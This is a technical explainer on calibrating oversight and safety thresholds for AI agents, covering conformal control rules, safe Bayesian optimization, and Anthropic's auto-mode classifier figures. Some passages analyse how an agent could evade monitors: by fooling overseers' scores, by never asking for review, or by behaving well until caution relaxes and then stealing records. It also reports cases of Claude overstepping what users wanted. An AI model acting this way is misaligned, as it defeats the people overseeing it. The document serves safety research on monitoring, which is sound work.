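Among the thresholds that qualify, the method chooses the one that saves the most computation. If none qualifies, the check always runs.

The confidence limit uses the Wilson interval, a standard approximation that sets the limit too low when there are no failures. Five tasks without a loss would put the limit under 15%, whereas the exact 80% limit is 27.5%. The examples Xu and colleagues report had at least 50 clean calibration tasks, so their limits were much tighter, between 0.5% and 1.4%. They also acknowledge that each limit holds for one threshold at a time and does not cover the search over many, a problem that Learn then Test would fix.

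In six test settings with 100 to 250 tasks each, the method saved 8.6% to 31.2% of the computation, and one task ended worse than it would have if every check had been run. The experiments also showed that a rule can look safe on one batch of tasks and fail on the next. For programming tasks, the researchers tried skipping the check whenever two models had written programs with the same structure. On one batch of 100 tasks, this rule skipped 93 checks without causing any failures. On the next, it skipped 94, and two programs failed because both models had made the same mistake. Requiring both programs to pass some visible tests as well prevented those two failures.

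### The Oversight Game

A developer can also train the agent to recognize when it needs oversight, so nobody has to choose a threshold. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while an overseer chooses whether to trust or oversee. The overseer can change or stop an action only if the agent asks and the overseer has chosen to oversee. Both receive the same reward, which subtracts a large penalty for a violation and a small one for each question and each act of oversight.

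The ratio of these penalties acts as a threshold. In a simple test where an agent crosses a grid with patches of lava, the penalty is 50 points for a violation and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If oversight always prevents the violation, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation without it is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. The developer still has to decide how bad a violation is compared with an interruption, but can do so without running an unsafe setting on real work.

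The main experiment used 144 simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when it is unclear who is on the guest list. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters, one as the agent and one as the overseer, on 114 of the tasks and tested them on the other 30. Averaged over ten training runs, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the overseer watched 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones.

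They also prove that, under certain conditions on the rewards, an agent that gains by acting instead of asking cannot make the human worse off. If the agent and the human have identical rewards, this is true by definition, because any gain for the agent is also a gain for the human. If their rewards differ by a limited amount, the human's possible loss is limited too.

The "human" in the experiment was a language model, and the researchers wrote the probability and severity of harm into each scenario. A human overseer gets tired and rarely knows these numbers. Also, nobody can intervene unless the agent asks, so the design offers no protection against an agent that avoids asking.

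### How Anthropic calibrates its own safeguards

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for auto mode. In March 2026, its classifier worked in two stages. A fast filter, which Anthropic instructed to err on the side of blocking, checked each action that simpler rules had not already approved. A slower stage then reasoned about the actions the filter flagged. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

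| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, real cases | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts needless blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 calls, but more than doubles the misses. Anthropic accepted this because it compares auto mode mainly with having no checks at all. It says auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reads every request. Neither version would meet the company's 5% limit on the real cases.

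Anthropic then hired Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, to insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier, while Apollo withheld others for a second test. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. A change that improves a safeguard overall can therefore make it worse in particular cases.

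Another evaluation ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this would put the success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the ten attempts at each scenario will probably succeed or fail together, which would leave only 72 independent trials and raise the upper bound to about 4%.

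Anthropic released auto mode gradually, first using it internally, then making it the default for individual and team plans from 14 August, while large organizations still had to switch it on. In October it announced it would extend the default to most Claude apps. A gradual release limits how many people a bad setting can hurt, but the first users are still at risk.

Anthropic adjusts refusals in the same order as safe optimization, starting strict, measuring and then loosening, as it did with Fable 5's biology safeguards. It uses the term "safety margin" for the extra requests it blocks, which include harmless ones and some low-risk ones that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. This margin was wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic again chose a wider margin in cybersecurity for the more capable Fable 5.1, though it reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had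 at launch. Fewer refusals only indicate that the model is more useful, so a developer needs a separate test to show that harmful requests still fail.

### From staged failures to real ones

A developer who sets a live threshold from staged failures relies on an argument with five premises:

1. The labels are right, so each staged violation is something the oversight ought to stop.
2. With 95% confidence, the oversight misses at most 5% of violations like the staged ones.
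3. The monitor and the reviewers work as well in live use as they did in the test.
4. Real violations are no harder to catch than staged ones.
5. All of this stays true after the threshold changes.

If all five hold, the company can be 95% confident that the new setting is safe.

Learn then Test handles the second premise. Labels can be a problem even in careful work. In Safety Sentry's test set, people agreed with 92% of the final labels, so the disputed 8% was larger than the 5% error rates the researchers were measuring. The company can support the third premise by giving its reviewers a full week's workload in the test, though people who know they are in a test may behave differently. The fifth premise can fail if users or agents adapt to the new threshold.

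The fourth premise is the weakest. Auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on who collected the cases. It was 5.7% for synthetic leaks, 7% for Apollo's attacks after the improvements, 11% for the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study with paid testers, and 17% for the real cases. In an outside stress test, it let through 115 of the 142 actions that the testers considered dangerous, or 81%, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. That test used 128 scenarios from routine server maintenance, such as cleaning up old branches of code, and varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do.

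These figures come from different versions and use different definitions of danger, so they do not measure the same thing. In the stress test, 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier. Even so, the gap between Anthropic's synthetic and real cases is too large to be luck. If the true rate were 5.7% for both, the chance of missing nine or more of the 52 real cases would be about 1 in 400.

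The miss rate on real traffic may not be lower than the 7% measured on Apollo's staged attacks, and Anthropic warns against treating the two as the same. Although Anthropic describes the attacks as more malicious than Claude's unprompted behavior, a malicious action can be easier to catch than a well-meant one. Sending stolen data to an unknown server is clearly unauthorized, but in most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger and wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

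Staged cases are better when they are built from real incidents. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the 95% interval around the classifier's 17% miss rate runs from about 8% to 30%. The cases also include only actions that somebody noticed. If unnoticed actions are also harder for the classifier to catch, its true miss rate is higher.

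The developer can also hold back entire kinds of failure, as Chen and colleagues did with the email service. If the miss rate rises from 5% to 8% on a kind that is new to the system, the developer has a rough idea of how much margin to allow for unforeseen kinds. Improving that estimate requires holding back more kinds of failure rather than more cases of each.

Finally, the company can calculate how much surprise it could absorb. Suppose its oversight misses at most 3% of the kinds of violation it has staged, and all of the violations of any other kind. If s is the share of real violations that are of another kind, the setting is safe as long as

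(1 − s) × 3% + s ≤ 5%,

which means that s can be at most about 2%. To defend that figure, the company would have to look for violations that its monitor did not flag, for instance by auditing a random sample of low-scoring actions.

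## Tolerating a chosen rate of failures

The methods so far require knowledge that a developer may not have, such as how steep g can be or how closely staged violations resemble real ones. A developer who accepts some failures needs to know much less. They watch live results, tighten oversight after each failure, and loosen it slightly after each round without one. Over time, the share of rounds with a failure settles at or below a target α chosen in advance.

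### Three promises

Suppose the company plans 40 trials of its monitor, all starting from a safe seed. A method could make one of three promises about them:

| Promise | What it means for 40 trials | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| No unsafe setting, ever | All 40 are safe | A valid Lipschitz constant and a hard limit on measurement error |
| No unsafe setting, with probability 1 − δ | With δ = 1%, a 99% chance that all 40 are safe | The right kernel and an upper limit on the RKHS norm of g |
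| A violation rate of at most α | With α = 5%, at most two are unsafe | Which trials were unsafe, soon after they happen |

LoSBO gives the guarantee in the top row, and SafeOpt gives the one in the middle row. δ and α are easy to confuse. A δ of 1% is the chance that the guarantee doesn't hold, which the company hopes never happens. An α of 5% is the failure rate the company accepts, and methods that use α tend to reach it.

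Irreversible harm calls for a guarantee of no unsafe settings, or for a tiny δ. A somewhat larger δ may be acceptable when a failure destroys a replaceable quadrotor. A violation rate suits failures that are frequent, small and easy to repair. For example, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, simulated a robot that picks items off a conveyor belt. A faster belt brings more items but also more failed grasps, and it doesn't matter which grasps fail as long as few do. Their controller adjusted the speed without knowing how failures depended on it. Over 1,000 simulated runs, it kept the average failure rate within the 5% target and did about as well as a controller that knew the right speed from the start.

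A violation rate also doesn't measure how bad the unsafe trials are. One of the company's two unsafe trials could be at θ = 1, where almost every violation gets through.

### Online conformal calibration

The rule behind these methods is short:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η × (loss − α).

Here λ is the degree of caution in round t, and η is a step size. The loss is 1 for a round with a failure and 0 for a clean round, although it can also take values in between. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a failure raises λ by 0.095 and a clean round lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen clean rounds cancel one failure, so caution holds steady only when one round in 20 fails.

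Gibbs and Candès proposed an early version in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) for forecasts that give a range of values. Their method widened the range when too many outcomes fell outside it. Lekeufack and colleagues applied the idea directly to decisions. Both methods are online, meaning that they learn from results as they arrive, whereas *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, calibrates its threshold once on a fixed labelled set.

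Adding up the rule over n rounds gives

average loss = α + (final λ − starting λ) / (η × n).

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any sequence of events, even one an adversary chooses. If λ has an upper limit, the fraction shrinks as n grows, and the average loss can't stay above α for long.

The ceiling exists if some level of caution keeps the average loss over the next K rounds at or below the target, as long as λ stays at or above that level. Lekeufack and colleagues call this condition *eventually safe*. They allow K rounds because a robot already moving toward a person may need several steps to get away.

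The rule guarantees very little about any single round. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a procedure that meets the target without using any data. The procedure is as cautious as possible in a fraction 1 − α of the rounds and not cautious at all in the rest. For example, a company with enough good reviewers could keep its share of unsafe weeks to 5% by reviewing everything for 19 weeks and nothing in the twentieth.

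Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, use a stricter measure that detects such tricks. For each round, they take the probability of a failure given everything that came before and measure how far it is from α. In the company's 20 weeks, the gap is 5 points in each of the first 19 and 95 points in the last, or 9.5 points on average. Their algorithm updates its calibration set when it detects a change in the data, and they prove that its total gap is close to the smallest any method could achieve. The proof requires the data from different rounds to be independent, which an agent's successive actions usually aren't. Even with a gap of zero, every round would still have a 5% chance of failure.

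### Safe Bayesian optimization with a target rate

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, combine this rule with SafeOpt. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, chooses trials the way SafeOpt does but adjusts the scaling factor b in response to results. Its safety guarantee does not require smoothness, a correct kernel or a limit on the RKHS norm, but α must be above zero.

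The method keeps a running score e, which follows the update rule:

e(t+1) = e(t) + η × (unsafe − a).

The term "unsafe" is 1 if the last setting was unsafe and 0 otherwise, and a is a working target somewhat stricter than α. The method then sets b so that a share e of a bell curve lies within b standard deviations of its center. For example, b is 0.67 when e is 0.5, and 2 when e is 0.954. Once e reaches 1, b is infinite, so only the seed remains in the safe set. Trials at the seed are safe, which stops e from rising further.

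Suppose the company plans 40 trials with α = 5% and starts at b = 2. With η = 2, the value in most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the working target a is 2.5%. Each safe trial lowers e by 0.05. After three safe trials, b has dropped from 2 to 1.3, so the method accepts settings on much weaker evidence. If the fourth trial is unsafe, e jumps to about 2.75. The method then returns to the seed and stays there for about 35 trials, nearly all that remain, which takes about four years at six weeks per trial.

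The starting score matters. If e starts at 0, so does b, and the method ignores uncertainty. After the company's measurement of 5 points at θ = 0, the Gaussian process's estimate is above zero at every setting, though only barely at the loose end, so every setting would qualify, including θ = 1. This is consistent with the theorem, because one unsafe trial out of 40 is within the quota.

A short search allows no unsafe trials, even at a tolerated failure rate of 5%. The proof works only if *a* is positive, which with the company's numbers takes at least 21 trials, or about two and a half years. SafeOpt needed seven runs to reach θ = 0.45, and 5% of seven is 0.35, which is less than one trial.

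When measurements are noisy, the developer can't be sure which trials were unsafe. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a trial as unsafe unless its measured margin exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff depends on how often large errors occur, which the developer must know or estimate. With 40 trials, 90% confidence, and bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the cutoff is about 1.4 points, so the company would treat any measured miss rate above 3.6% as a violation. The true violation rate then stays within 5% with a probability of at least 90%.

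In simulations where both methods used a length-scale three times too long, SAFE-BOCP kept its violation rate below its 30% target throughout the search. SafeOpt aims for no violations, but its rate exceeded 30% for a substantial part of the search. SAFE-BOCP also found a better setting, 97.5% as good as the best possible, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt. With the right kernel and a valid norm, SafeOpt had no violations and did almost as well as SAFE-BOCP with a 10% target (83% of the best possible, compared with 84.5%). A developer who knows these properties of g therefore gains little by tolerating violations.

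The researchers also tested the methods on film recommendations, with 100 films for each of ten users. A recommendation counted as unsafe if the user had rated the film below four stars out of five. SafeOpt made some unsafe recommendations, and SAFE-BOCP kept its failure rate within each target the researchers set. This kind of guarantee suits failures about as minor as watching a disappointing film.

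### Safety relative to an unobserved baseline

Some limits are relative, such as "no worse than the old drug would have been". A patient who receives the new drug can't also receive the old one, so nobody observes the outcome the limit refers to. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* extends SAFE-BOCP to this case by replacing the missing outcome with a cautious estimate.

Suppose the company wants each of its agent's tasks to turn out at most 5 points worse, on a quality scale of 100, than it would have under the old threshold. The method has four steps:

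1. It trains a predictor on past tasks under the old threshold.
2. On other past tasks, it measures how far the real score exceeded the prediction. Say the excess was at most 8 points in 99% of them.
3. For a new task with a predicted score of 70, it takes 78 as an upper bound on what the old threshold would have achieved.
4. It counts the task as a violation if the score under the new threshold is below 78 − 5 = 73.

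The upper bound is wrong in a share ε of cases, here 1%, so some violations go unnoticed. To make up for them, the method passes a stricter target to SAFE-BOCP:

α′ = (α − ε) / (1 − ε).

With α = 5% and ε = 1%, the stricter target is about 4%. If the safety limit involves four such estimates, each with a 1% error, the target falls to about 1%, which leaves almost no room for exploration.

The upper bound is valid only if the old cases are interchangeable with the new ones, or if the developer can weight the old cases to correct for the difference. A hospital with older patients than the one that supplied the data could give more weight to the older patients in the records. The guarantee weakens as the weights become less accurate.

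In tests on films and a simulated chemical reaction, the method kept violations below the target, and most of the violations it counted were not real. It was more cautious than a version that knew the missing outcomes, and it often fell back on the baseline when the tolerance was small. The paper's motivating example is a blood pressure trial, but the paper warns that controlling the violation rate alone "is not sufficient for most high-risk applications", including medical ones.

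### Calibrated Collective Oversight

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the update rule to an AI agent's individual actions. Scalable oversight means supervising a system that may be more capable than its supervisors. In the paper's method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, several weaker overseers score each action the agent considers, and λ determines how much their concerns count.

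One of the possible actions is always a *baseline action* a₀, such as asking the user or doing nothing. If q₁ to q_N are the overseers' scores, the penalty for an action a is

Δ(a) = |q₁(a) − q₁(a₀)| + … + |q_N(a) − q_N(a₀)|,

and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

U(a) − λ × Δ(a),

where U(a) is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is. Ties go to the baseline.

Suppose the company's agent has to deliver a report and three overseers score its options out of 10:

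| Action | Usefulness | Overseers' scores | Penalty | Value at λ = 0 | Value at λ = 0.3 | Value at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload to an outside site | 8 | 4, 3, 8 | 12 | 8 | 4.4 | −28 |
| Save to an internal drive | 6 | 9, 8, 9 | 1 | 6 | 5.7 | 3 |
| Ask the user (baseline) | 3 | 9, 9, 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With no caution, the agent uploads the report. At λ = 0.3 it saves the report internally, and at λ = 3 it asks the user. The overseers don't need to agree on what the agent should do, as long as a harmful action changes their scores.

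Overman and Bayati adapted the penalty from an earlier method, Attainable Utility Preservation, which kept λ fixed and required the developer to compute the best achievable result for each of several side goals. Their version accepts any numerical score, including one from a small language model.

Because the penalty uses absolute differences, it also penalizes actions that the overseers consider safer than the baseline. A worse problem is that an action might fool the overseers. If they gave the upload the same scores as asking the user, its penalty would be zero and no value of λ would prevent it. If the scores for the two actions differed by only 0.5 in total, λ would have to reach 10 to guarantee that the agent preferred asking, instead of 0.42 with the scores in the table.

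### The theorem and its numbers

The theorem requires that the baseline action never cause a loss, and that every other action have a penalty above zero. It also requires a finite number of situations and actions. There is then a level of caution at which the agent takes the baseline everywhere. Call it the safe caution. If the starting caution is at most η above it, then after n rounds

average loss ≤ α + ((safe caution − starting caution) / η + 1) / n.

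The proof combines the arithmetic of the update rule with an upper bound on λ. Once λ reaches the safe caution, the agent causes no losses and λ falls. λ can therefore rise to at most one step above the safe caution, after a failure just below it.

With α = 0.05, η = 0.1, a starting caution of 0 and a safe caution of 1, the bound is

0.05 + (1/0.1 + 1)/n = 0.05 + 11/n.

The violation rate is therefore at most 16% after 100 rounds and 6.1% after 1,000.

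These figures are close to the worst that can happen. Suppose the agent does harm whenever λ is below 1. It fails in each of the first 11 rounds, while λ climbs from 0 to 1.045. After ten clean rounds, λ drops below 1 and the agent fails again, then every 20 rounds after that. It fails 15 times in the first 100 rounds and 60 times in the first 1,000, in each case one fewer than the bound allows.

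A larger step shortens the early period of extra failures. With η = 1, the bound after 100 rounds is 7%. But each clean round then lowers λ by 0.05, so 20 clean rounds in a row can take it from 1 to 0. If the developer knows a safe level of caution, starting there lowers the bound after 100 rounds to 6% without this side effect.

The rule can also push λ below zero, which would reward the agent for departing from the baseline. In one of their experiments, Overman and Bayati prevent this by resetting any negative λ to zero, and the upper bound still holds.

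### Noisy and delayed feedback

The theorem assumes that the controller sees every loss exactly and at once. Overman and Bayati prove weaker versions for when it does not. If the reported losses are sometimes too high and sometimes too low but right on average, the bound grows by

σ × √(2 ln(1/δ) / n),

where σ describes the size of the errors and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With σ = 0.2 and δ = 5%, this adds about 5 percentage points after 100 rounds and 1.5 after 1,000.

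Errors in one direction don't average out. Suppose the company's audits find only two of every three failures. The controller holds the rate of detected failures at 5%, so the real rate settles at 7.5%. If the audits miss one kind of failure entirely, the agent can repeat it indefinitely without raising λ.

Delay does less lasting damage. If the controller learns of each loss at most D rounds late, the bound grows by D/n. If it updates once a day and learns of failures up to 54 days late, as in the Medicare breach, the delay raises the example's bound from 16% to 70% at 100 days and from 6.1% to 11.5% at 1,000 days. The D/n term shrinks toward zero as n grows, but a company that retrains its agent every few months may never reach a large enough n.

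### Results in text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which the player can earn points by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 served as five overseers, one each for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the available action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the controller did not penalize the player for unavoidable ones. Each configuration had ten runs of 100 steps, with η = 0.1 and a starting caution of 0.

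| Target | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Points | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Overman and Bayati suggest that the results for the 5% target are slightly high because 100 steps are too few for the effect of the start to fade. A 15% target did not reduce points in *Hero of Kendrickstone* but reduced them by about a fifth in *Pendragon Rising*. In a separate code review experiment, results were also within three percentage points of each target from 1% to 20%.

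Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the player and also, in separate calls, the judge of which actions were violations. Any violation the judge missed would not have made the controller more cautious.

### Finding the limit by crossing it

A developer who wants no failures at all might set α to zero. The rule is then

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η × loss.

The controller becomes stricter after a failure but never relaxes, because a clean round leaves λ unchanged. If the company starts at full caution, it stays there forever, even if less caution would be safe. If it starts at zero, the safe level is 1, and η = 0.1, it may need ten failures to reach that level.

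With any α above zero, the controller loosens after every round without a failure, so it keeps loosening until failures begin. SafeOpt is designed to estimate the limit without crossing it, but this kind of controller finds the limit by crossing it, and failures then continue at about the rate α for as long as it runs.

In another of Overman and Bayati's experiments, an agent crosses a grid and harms any animals in the cells it enters. In summer, when animals were plentiful, the adaptive controller did less harm than a fixed λ (61 against 88, counted in animals). Conditions improved in winter, when there were few animals, so the controller relaxed and did more harm than the fixed λ (55 against 19). Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade, since the agent also explored nearly twice as many cells. If each animal were a leaked medical record, the company would prefer fewer leaks in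 winter, even if the agent explored less.

A quiet period can also lead to a run of failures afterward. In the numerical example, 200 clean rounds lower λ from 1 to 0. If the company then installs a new agent that does harm whenever λ is below 1, the agent will fail 11 times in a row before λ returns to 1.

This method is impractical for rare disasters. Suppose the company tolerates one catastrophe in a million rounds. With η = 0.1, each clean round lowers λ by one ten-millionth. If the company starts at a caution of 1 and the true limit is 0.5, the controller needs five million clean rounds to reach the limit, and only a catastrophe reveals that it has passed it. If the company starts at 0, the bound allows six catastrophes before the target has any effect. Overman and Bayati say that their method is "not as well-suited for extremely rare catastrophic events", and they recommend combining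 it with monitoring of individual actions.

### Mild violations as the controlled loss

The developer chooses what counts as a loss. Instead of a catastrophe, it could be a mild, reversible violation, such as an agent editing the wrong file when a backup exists. The controller would then make its mistakes on events that do little harm, and the developer would hope that the same caution also prevents serious failures.

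Planted test cases are an obvious candidate because a missed one does no damage. The company could lower θ by 0.0095 after each planted case that gets through and raise it by 0.0005 after each one the oversight stops. At 50 cases a day, θ would climb from 0.35 to 0.45 in about two weeks, whereas SafeOpt needed months. The miss rate would then hover around 5%, so θ would be on the unsafe side of the limit roughly half the time. If the agent's real violations are small and arrive evenly, they get through at about the tolerated rate on average, which may satisfy the company. But if one of them is the theft of every customer record, the value of θ on that day matters a great deal.

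A developer can also treat reversible and irreversible actions differently. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding when to check a tool-using agent's step before it runs, compares the harm the check is expected to prevent with the burden of checking. The method's estimate of how effective a check would be depends partly on whether the step can be undone. The developer could let a controller tune the oversight of file edits but keep deletions and outside uploads under a fixed rule that doesn't loosen, even after a long run of clean rounds.

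Without such a division, the rate of severe failures that α allows depends on the ratio of mild violations to severe ones. Suppose one mild violation in 1,000 comes with a severe one. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a week with a 5% rate of mild violations has 500 of them a week, and causes a severe failure every two weeks on average. To reduce that to one in ten years, the company would have to set α at about 0.02%. But the company can't measure this ratio without observing severe failures, and, as with near misses, a new threshold may change the ratio.

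A step size can also meet the target on average and still allow a dangerous failure. Lekeufack and colleagues had a simulated robot cross a busy square, with a target of staying at least two meters from the nearest person on average. With the smallest of four step sizes, the robot's average distance was 3.3 meters, but it came within 61 centimeters of someone, and the researchers recorded a collision. With the three larger step sizes, λ responded faster and there were no collisions.

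Whether a violation is reversible can depend on when someone finds it. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and takes up to 54 days to notice a bad deletion, some deletions it counted as mild will turn out to be permanent.

An agent that wanted to do serious harm could also exploit the rule by avoiding mild violations for 200 rounds, waiting for λ to fall from 1 to 0, and then stealing the customer records. The theorem still holds in this case, since it applies to any sequence of events, but the theft counts as a single loss of 1. The company could rate the theft at 1 and a misplaced file at 0.001, but the controller would then loosen after every misplaced file, because 0.001 is below an α of 0.05.

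## Learning when a single mistake cannot be undone

A company can accept a few failures only if it can recover from each one, and it can treat its trials as independent only if one trial doesn't affect the next. An agent's work often meets neither condition, because each action changes what the agent can do next, and some of those changes are permanent.

Suppose the company gives its agent more independence as it builds a record, starting at θ = 0.20 and raising θ by 0.01 after every 1,000 actions without a failure. After 25,000 such actions, nearly all of them edits to invoices and reports, θ is 0.45. Someone then asks the agent to retire an old storage server, which holds the only copy of ten years of contracts. Retiring the server means wiping its disks. The monitor scores the wipe at only 0.40 because a user asked for it, so nobody reviews it and the contracts are lost.

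By the 3/n rule, the clean record showed with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 8,300 document edits ends in a failure. The record covered only document edits, so this bound may not hold for other kinds of action.

### Safe now, with a way back

A *Markov decision process* describes a task as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state given the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In a *constrained* Markov decision process, each action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a) and also has a safety cost c(s, a). The aim is to

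maximize the expected total of r(s, a), subject to the expected total of c(s, a) ≤ d,

where d is the cost the developer tolerates. For the company's agent, the state includes every file, backup and unsent message.

An agent can stay within a limit on the expected total cost and still risk a disaster. If losing the contracts costs 1,000 and happens in one run out of 10,000, it adds only 0.1 to the expected cost. A stricter version therefore applies the limit to every state the agent visits, including those it visits while learning.

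An intervention can come too late even when no harm has occurred yet. Suppose the agent hands a message containing customer records to an outside mailing service, which will send it at midnight and accepts no cancellations. At noon nobody has received the message, but no action can now prevent the leak. The threshold therefore has to trigger an intervention before the handoff rather than at midnight.

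Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt to problems of this kind. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to those the agent may visit only if all of the following hold:

- Measurements at nearby states show that its safety margin is high enough.
- The agent can reach it in one step from a state it may already visit.
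- From there, the agent can return to the earlier set by passing only through states that the measurements show to be safe.

The algorithm then travels to whichever allowed state is most uncertain among those that could enlarge the set, and measures the margin there.

The researchers tested SafeMDP on a simulated Mars rover, using real height data for an area of 120 by 70 meters. The rover could damage itself on slopes steeper than 30 degrees, and the area contained a crater that it could enter but not leave. A version that checked only the slopes soon reached a state with no safe path onward. A version that checked only for a way back, on the assumption that the rover could drive out of anywhere, crossed the rim and attempted an unsafe slope. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move.

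Its theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually maps everything it can safely reach. The developer must supply a finite list of states, a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on the RKHS norm, and a seed set of states that the agent can travel between without leaving the set. The developer must also know exactly where each action leads. In the rover example, "left" was known to mean one square to the left, and only the heights were uncertain. For the company's agent, the developer would have to know that wiping this server destroys the last copy of something, and nobody knew that.

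More recent guarantees for constrained Markov decision processes have different requirements. The two algorithms that Plaut and colleagues discuss as earlier work need measured safety costs, regular resets, and a policy that the developer knows to be strictly safe, meaning that it stays within the limits with room to spare. According to Liaw and Plaut, guarantees that rely on this margin typically weaken in inverse proportion to its size. Resets are easy in a video game, and a company can restore a test database every night, but it cannot undo the leak of a customer list to a competitor.

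### Multiplying the chances of survival

In their work on avoiding catastrophe by asking for help, Plaut and colleagues drop all three requirements and instead give the agent a *mentor*, such as a doctor who supervises an AI surgeon. In each round, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks for help. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does the same.

Let μₜ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through all T rounds is then

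μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

If each action is 99.99% safe, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a week has about a 37% chance of getting through one week without an unsafe action. The usual goal in learning theory, an average loss that shrinks toward zero, is too weak here because the average over rounds still looks excellent. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of surviving all T rounds minus the agent's, and they want this difference to approach zero as T grows, without dividing it by T.

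The agent never observes any μₜ, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. To use an answer more than once, it needs some reason to think that advice carries over. Write m(x) for the mentor's action on input x. The assumption, called *local generalization*, is that for any two inputs x and x′,

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Following advice that the mentor gave for a similar case therefore adds little risk. Whether this is plausible depends on how the developer measures the distance between cases. If two emails differ by a single character, one may go to the company's auditor and the other to a stranger, so a useful measure would place them far apart.

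### Why a few questions may not be enough

Local generalization alone is not enough to keep the agent safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks the mentor for help shrinks toward zero, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly does not survive when the mentor certainly would have.

Their construction uses only small risks. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and the agent always has two possible actions. In each section, one action, chosen at random, is safe. The other action's risk rises from zero at the edges of the section to one in 20,000 in the middle, which is the steepest rise that L = 1 allows. Because the risk returns to zero at every edge, an answer in one section gives no information about the next.

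The agent handles a million inputs and asks 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections remain without an answer, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. So about 45% of its actions carry an average risk of one in 40,000:

1,000,000 × 0.45 / 40,000 ≈ 11.

The agent's chance of survival is about e⁻¹¹, or less than one in 50,000, though no single action had more than a one in 20,000 chance of being fatal. The theorem holds even if the agent knows L and every input in advance.

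An agent could escape the theorem by asking about a fixed share of its actions forever, but then it would never become independent.

### When the agent can ask less and less

The construction works because the mentor's behavior has no pattern, so every section needs its own answer, and longer deployments have more sections. If the mentor's rule comes from a limited family of rules known in advance, the agent can work out many cases from a few answers.

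*VC dimension* measures how limited a family of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family contains a rule for every possible combination of answers. For example, the family of rules of the form "approve transfers below some size and refuse the rest" has dimension 1. For a single transfer, some rule approves it and another refuses it, but for two transfers of different sizes, no rule refuses the smaller and approves the larger. In the construction with sections, the dimension grows without limit.

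Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the share of questions both approach zero if local generalization holds and the mentor's rule belongs to a known family that meets one of these conditions:

- The family has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs are spread out, so that no small region ever receives more than a fixed multiple of its even share of probability.
- The family has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure that allows an adversary to choose each input after seeing everything that came before.

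The size rule meets only the first condition. An adversary can keep choosing transfers larger than any the mentor has approved but smaller than any the mentor has refused, so the agent never runs out of doubtful cases.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. It keeps a list of candidate rules, each with a weight, and picks one at random in proportion to the weights.
2. In a small, random share of rounds it asks the mentor, and lowers the weight of every rule that would have answered differently.
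3. In the other rounds, it looks for the nearest stored case in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. If that case is too far away, it asks and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise, it acts.

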